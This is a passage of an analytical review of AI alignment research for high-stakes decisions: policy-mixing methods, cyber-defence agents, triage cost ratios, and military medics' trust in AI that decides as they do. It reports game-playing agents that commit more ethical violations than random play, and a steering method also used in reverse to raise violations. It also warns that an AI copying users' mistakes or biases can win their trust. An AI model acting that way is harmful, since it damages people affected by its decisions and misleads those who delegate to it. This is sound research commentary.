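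P(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent) + α × P(classifiers)

At α = 0 the agent plays as trained, and at α = 1 the classifiers decide alone. Changing α requires no retraining.

Over ten games, the original agent earned 29.7% of the available points and committed 62% more ethical violations than random play. With the new method at α = 0.5, it earned 15.6% and committed about as many violations as random play. An older method, which penalizes harmful actions during training, earned 27.7% with 6% more violations than random play. On these totals, the older method seems to offer the better trade-off. The new method is more useful against a single kind of behavior, and at α = 1 it cut killing to half the random level. Mujtaba and colleagues also used it in reverse, to make an agent trained to behave well commit more violations.

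*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) combines this mixing with the distance rule. The method scores each defensive action for its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and gives actions nearer the target a higher probability. The table shows results from a simulated network of 16 machines, with confidentiality as the target. The reward measures how well the agent protects the rest of the network, and the best possible reward is zero.

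| Defender | Aligned actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors only, never intervenes | 0% | −3,199 |
| Trained, unaligned | 0% | −588 |
| Half trained policy, half alignment rule | 53% | −991 |
| Alignment rule alone | 100% | −3,648 |
| Switches to the rule after detecting a relevant attack | 52% | −970 |
| Retrained with a bonus for aligned actions | 90% | −723 |

Following the alignment rule alone left the rest of the network worse off than not intervening at all. The retrained agent had the best balance here, but it has to be trained again whenever priorities change, and it did badly on larger networks. With 46 machines and availability as the target, only 6% of its actions were aligned, while the half-and-half mixture stayed at 50%.

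That stability is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts the actions that the alignment rule favors, and a half-and-half mixture follows the rule about half the time on a network of any size. Mujtaba and colleagues set one priority at a time and leave combinations to future work, although trading off several priorities is a stated aim of the program's second phase.

### Values as a cost ratio

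The 2026 emergency triage study by Yamin and colleagues, which was not part of ITM, separates a model's factual estimate of the chance of an emergency from its value judgment about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily.

The researchers applied this to an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at identifying which patients were at higher risk. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Much of the failure seems to come from how the service weighed these two kinds of error. But the service's decisions were also worse than they could have been using GPT-5-mini's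 probability estimates, and the researchers could not rerun the original service.

The sample is small because the 64 emergencies come from only four cases, each with 16 variants that differ in details such as the patient's race and sex. On a broader set that also counted less clear-cut cases as emergencies, the improvement was about 30%.

When no priorities were stated, the cost ratios implied by the 18 model configurations in the study varied widely. An unaligned baseline therefore reflects values that nobody chose and that can change with the model or its reasoning setting.

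A cost ratio is easier to interpret than an attribute score. Ten to one means the same thing in every case, and clinicians can argue about whether it is right. A care score of 0.8 has meaning only relative to the annotators' labels. The ratio also keeps the medical facts in the decision. Under the distance rule, anything outside the target has no direct effect, so if the target contains only moral merit, the system should choose the more deserving patient however badly the other is injured. But a ratio between two kinds of error can't express loyalty or merit, so it couldn't replace the ITM attributes.

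### Who sets the target

These methods extend steerable pluralistic alignment, in which a model follows a chosen person's values. *Steerable Pluralism* provides public tests with graded targets on several attributes at once, and scoring lets a user see how the system rated each option. However, all the ITM methods assume the target has already been set.

In an example from the poster by Adams and colleagues, an army medic has to choose whether to treat a soldier from the medic's own unit or a wounded adversary, under rules that require treating American and other casualties neutrally. With the target for ingroup bias set at 90 out of 100, the system treats the soldier because of his affiliation, and this counts as successful alignment. The commander responsible for the rules, the medic and the adversary would probably each set a different target for ingroup bias.

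The distance rule can't settle such a disagreement. Averaging a target of 0 with a target of 1 gives 0.5, which may select an option that neither person wants, and pluralistic alignment was meant to avoid such averaging. Steering by one person's values makes sense for a choice that mainly affects that person, such as a health insurance plan. In triage, the patients bear most of the consequences, and none of these methods gives them a say. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital's clinicians specify the cost ratio, but acknowledge that a remote clinic, an anxious parent or a public-health payer could reasonably prefer a different one. They don't propose how to choose among these ratios.

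## Whether people trust and delegate to an AI that decides as they do

In the program's trust experiments, researchers measure how a medic makes decisions, set one system to decide the same way and another to decide differently, and ask the medic how much they trust each. In the most recent results, military medics preferred the system that decided as they did, but this similarity explained only about 5% of the variation in their trust. It is also unclear whether medics would notice if such a system performed badly.

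### Measuring how a medic decides

McVay and colleagues, the program's evaluators, used forced-choice triage questions to score military participants on four attributes.

| Attribute | What a high score means | Closest attribute in the 2024 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Moral desert |
| Affiliation focus | Ranks patients by how closely they belong to the medic's own unit | Fairness, reversed |
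| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when triage is dangerous | None |
| Search or stay | Looks for more patients in a mass-casualty event instead of treating those at hand | Continuing care, reversed |

The new attributes leave out protocol focus, risk aversion and utilitarianism, which were on the 2024 list, and reduce fairness to a single kind of favoritism. They should be easier to measure. Choosing a soldier from one's own unit over an equally injured stranger directly shows affiliation focus, whereas identifying the risk-averse option in the 2024 dataset could require calculating variance. But the profile no longer covers whether a medic would give up on one badly hurt patient to save several others, which is a central question when casualties outnumber medics.

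Cohn and colleagues, at Soar Technology, explain why it is hard to establish ground truth for any such attribute. Nobody can observe an attribute directly, and there is no accepted standard for how much of it a decision shows. For example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible may start with the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the most critical ones once enough are safe, so different choices can reflect the same priority. Experts can give each answer a fixed score, but the measurement then depends partly on their own view of what the answer means.

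In an internal test, the Soar team found that when they expressed a target as a single number, even decisions designed to match it perfectly got alignment scores of only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, so they switched to probability distributions.

The researchers later replaced the experts' scores with data from a calibration group. People in this group answer both simple trade-off questions about an attribute and the realistic scenarios, so the researchers can estimate how likely people at each level of the attribute are to choose each option in a scenario. Suppose 80% of people who put a high weight on the number of lives saved would treat three moderately wounded patients before one critical patient, compared with 30% of people who put a low weight on it. A new participant who makes this choice probably puts a high weight on lives saved, but the researchers need several such answers to be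 confident. The method still assumes that the simple questions measure the attribute correctly.

### The experiment with military medics

McVay and colleagues' slides are undated, but the Military Health System Research Symposium lists them among its 2026 presentations. The meeting opened in Florida on August 3, according to the Military Health System's *Top military health official kicks off annual symposium* (2026). The slides leave out details that a full paper would normally include. For example, the team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, but reports results for 64 without explaining the difference.

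The experiment had four steps:

1. The participant answered the attribute questions.
2. The researchers picked the alignment targets closest to and furthest from the participant's own scores.
3. The participant saw triage decisions by a system set to the closest target (aligned), a system set to the furthest (misaligned), and the unaligned baseline.
4. The participant rated each system for trust and made forced choices about which one to delegate to.

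Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the target contained one attribute (p = .002) and .23 when it contained several (p < .001). When forced to choose, they picked the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time.

### What the numbers mean

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other explains. Here that is 0.22² = 0.048 or 0.23² = 0.053, so about 95% of the variation in trust comes from something other than alignment, such as some people's tendency to give high ratings to everything.

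The two results are compatible, even though the 85% figure looks much stronger. Suppose half the medics rate the baseline 2 out of 5, the other half rate it 4, and all of them rate the aligned system half a point higher. The correlation between alignment and trust would be only about .24, because most of the variation in ratings is between medics. Yet every medic would choose the aligned system in a forced choice, which doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

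The slides also report only choices between algorithms, whereas DARPA's 2022 plan included a human professional as an option. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how many decisions medics would hand over to an AI.

McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75 for delegation, which means that each one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplies the odds of preferring the aligned system by that amount. For someone with a 50% chance of choosing it, a one-unit rise would increase that chance to 73%. The slides don't give the size of a unit, so it could be the difference between two similar medics or between two opposites.

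Because the researchers controlled which system was aligned and each participant judged several systems, the result can't just reflect trusting people happening to resemble the AI. But they used the closest and furthest targets, and leaving out the middling matches tends to increase the correlation. According to the slides, the aligned and baseline systems differed in alignment by more than people's attribute scores vary. Alignment would probably predict medics' trust less well if the systems they compared differed only as much as their colleagues do.

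McVay and colleagues also report that the aligned systems did better than the baseline on targets from real participants, and that differences in alignment held across language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek. Their summary doesn't give the size of the improvement or the number of targets, which readers would need to judge these claims.

The slides also report that the attribute scores predicted behavior in virtual reality, where participants could move around and act more freely than in a text scenario. This check is important because a medic may answer a written question one way and act differently under pressure. The slides list effects on the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, the tagging of casualties, proximity, and responses to a threat, but don't give correlations, error rates or a sample size, or specify which attribute predicted which behavior.

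### Results from other experiments

Soar Technology's first structured test found no significant link between alignment and trust. The 32 participants were military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. The two attributes were volume of life (the weight given to the number of lives saved) and quality of life (the weight given to how well survivors will function afterward). Cohn and colleagues thought that about 12 questions per attribute were too few and that participants had found the scenarios unclear. With only 32 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a correlation as small as .22.

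For the next study, they added a severity score for each patient's injuries and showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected. They also cut each scenario to six questions, although they had partly blamed the earlier result on having too few questions. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data using the calibration group, it predicted both.

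The team developed the new scoring after seeing the disappointing result, so although better measurement can reveal a link hidden by noise, the quality-of-life finding needs confirmation with new participants. McVay and colleagues' results support the general link between alignment and trust, but they don't confirm this finding because they involve different attributes.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports an ITM pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training, 218 recruited through Reddit and 45 through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios, then saw a synthetic decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in similar scenarios with different injuries. Alignment meant only that the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant,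 and was not based on a profile of attributes.

The correlation with trust was .15 for the Reddit group and .22 for the MTurk group. In a regression, a matching choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). Part of this association may come from the trust survey itself, which also asked whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, so people would have given higher ratings just by noticing the match.

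The pilot also compared showing explanations by default, putting them behind a button, and giving none. Compared with no explanation, one shown by default multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when the AI disagreed with the participant and by 1.1 when it agreed, but the difference between these effects is well within chance. Smith and colleagues' regression therefore doesn't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when the AI agreed with the participant.

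The program's researchers have also published more formal accounts. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page validation study presented at an IEEE conference on AI that May. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), whose title gives the main finding, appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October and, as a journal article, is a better basis for the claim than a set of slides.

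Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory worked with DARPA on a trial in October 2025, at a barracks in Colchester and an air base at Brize Norton. As Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal*, the researchers first assessed how participants weighed factors such as saving the most lives, quality of life, and a casualty's affiliation or role. They then set AI systems to match those preferences or depart from them. Each system acted as lead medic in a simulated mass-casualty event, and participants decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. Participants learned only afterward that the lead medic was an AI. The researchers were still analyzing the results when Langford wrote.

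Soar Technology's participants didn't know whether they were judging a human or an AI either. This keeps opinions about AI from affecting the ratings, but it means these experiments test trust in a set of decisions, while DARPA's hypothesis is about trust in AI. Knowing that the decision-maker is an AI could matter a lot. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and a 2022 study in which people delegated more readily to an AI, partly because it seemed less likely to act in its own interests.

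### Whether the trust is earned

One worry is that people may trust an AI that resembles them whether or not it decides well, and the civilian pilot makes this more plausible. Its participants had no medical training, so an AI's agreement with them was poor evidence that the AI was right. Yet their trust correlated with agreement about as strongly as the military participants' trust did. The two studies measured alignment differently, so the similar correlations may be a coincidence, but the link between agreement and trust evidently doesn't depend on expertise.

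This would also be a problem for using trust to judge alignment. *From Talk to Triage*, a perspective paper on alignment to particular users and contexts, proposes evaluating an AI's values and actions while considering how people trust it and delegate to it. If agreeing with people is enough to win their trust, an AI that copies a medic's mistakes could do well on trust and delegation.

The program replies that these decisions have no agreed right answer, so a medic who delegates one to a system that decides as they do isn't being fooled.

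This is a good reply about values, but triage also involves facts. A system can share all the medic's priorities and still be wrong about whether a patient is bleeding internally. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation has to weigh an agent's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. On this account, delegating every kind of problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in the agent's accuracy.

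Suppose a like-minded system misjudges injuries in 30% of cases and a less similar one in 10%, and each misjudgment leads to a bad decision. Suppose also that the second system's different values lead it to a choice the medic would reject in 10% of the remaining cases. The medic would then object to 30% of the first system's decisions and 19% of the second's, and should delegate to the second. McVay's team and the Soar researchers varied how closely the systems' priorities matched the participant's but not the systems' competence, so their results don't show whether medics would make this choice.

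Another problem is that the decisions an AI is aligned with may be unfair. Weller and Barkett (2026) studied this in *Whose Alignment?*, using organizations instead of individuals. They fitted a statistical model to an organization's past decisions to estimate how much weight each fact about a case had carried. They did the same for language models' decisions, then compared the weights. For fair-trial rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, language models whose weights were closer to the court's also matched its rulings more often (r = .85).

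A close match was less desirable for a set of German consumer credit decisions. Personal status and sex had a weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker 0.13, similar to legitimate factors such as length of employment (0.17). A system that copied these decisions perfectly could therefore reproduce discrimination.

When Weller and Barkett put the past weights in the prompt, the five models tested on the credit cases relied more on legitimate facts such as the length of the loan, whose weight rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But their average weight on personal status and sex hardly changed, and four of the five relied less on foreign-worker status. This might reflect training against discrimination. The models might also have generally failed to adopt the policy, since alignment stayed low and accuracy was near chance.

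Kitware's scoring method would probably weaken any such resistance, since the language model no longer makes the final choice. A medic who favors their own unit could then get a system that also favors it. Judging by the trust experiments, the medic would probably prefer that system to one that treated everyone alike.
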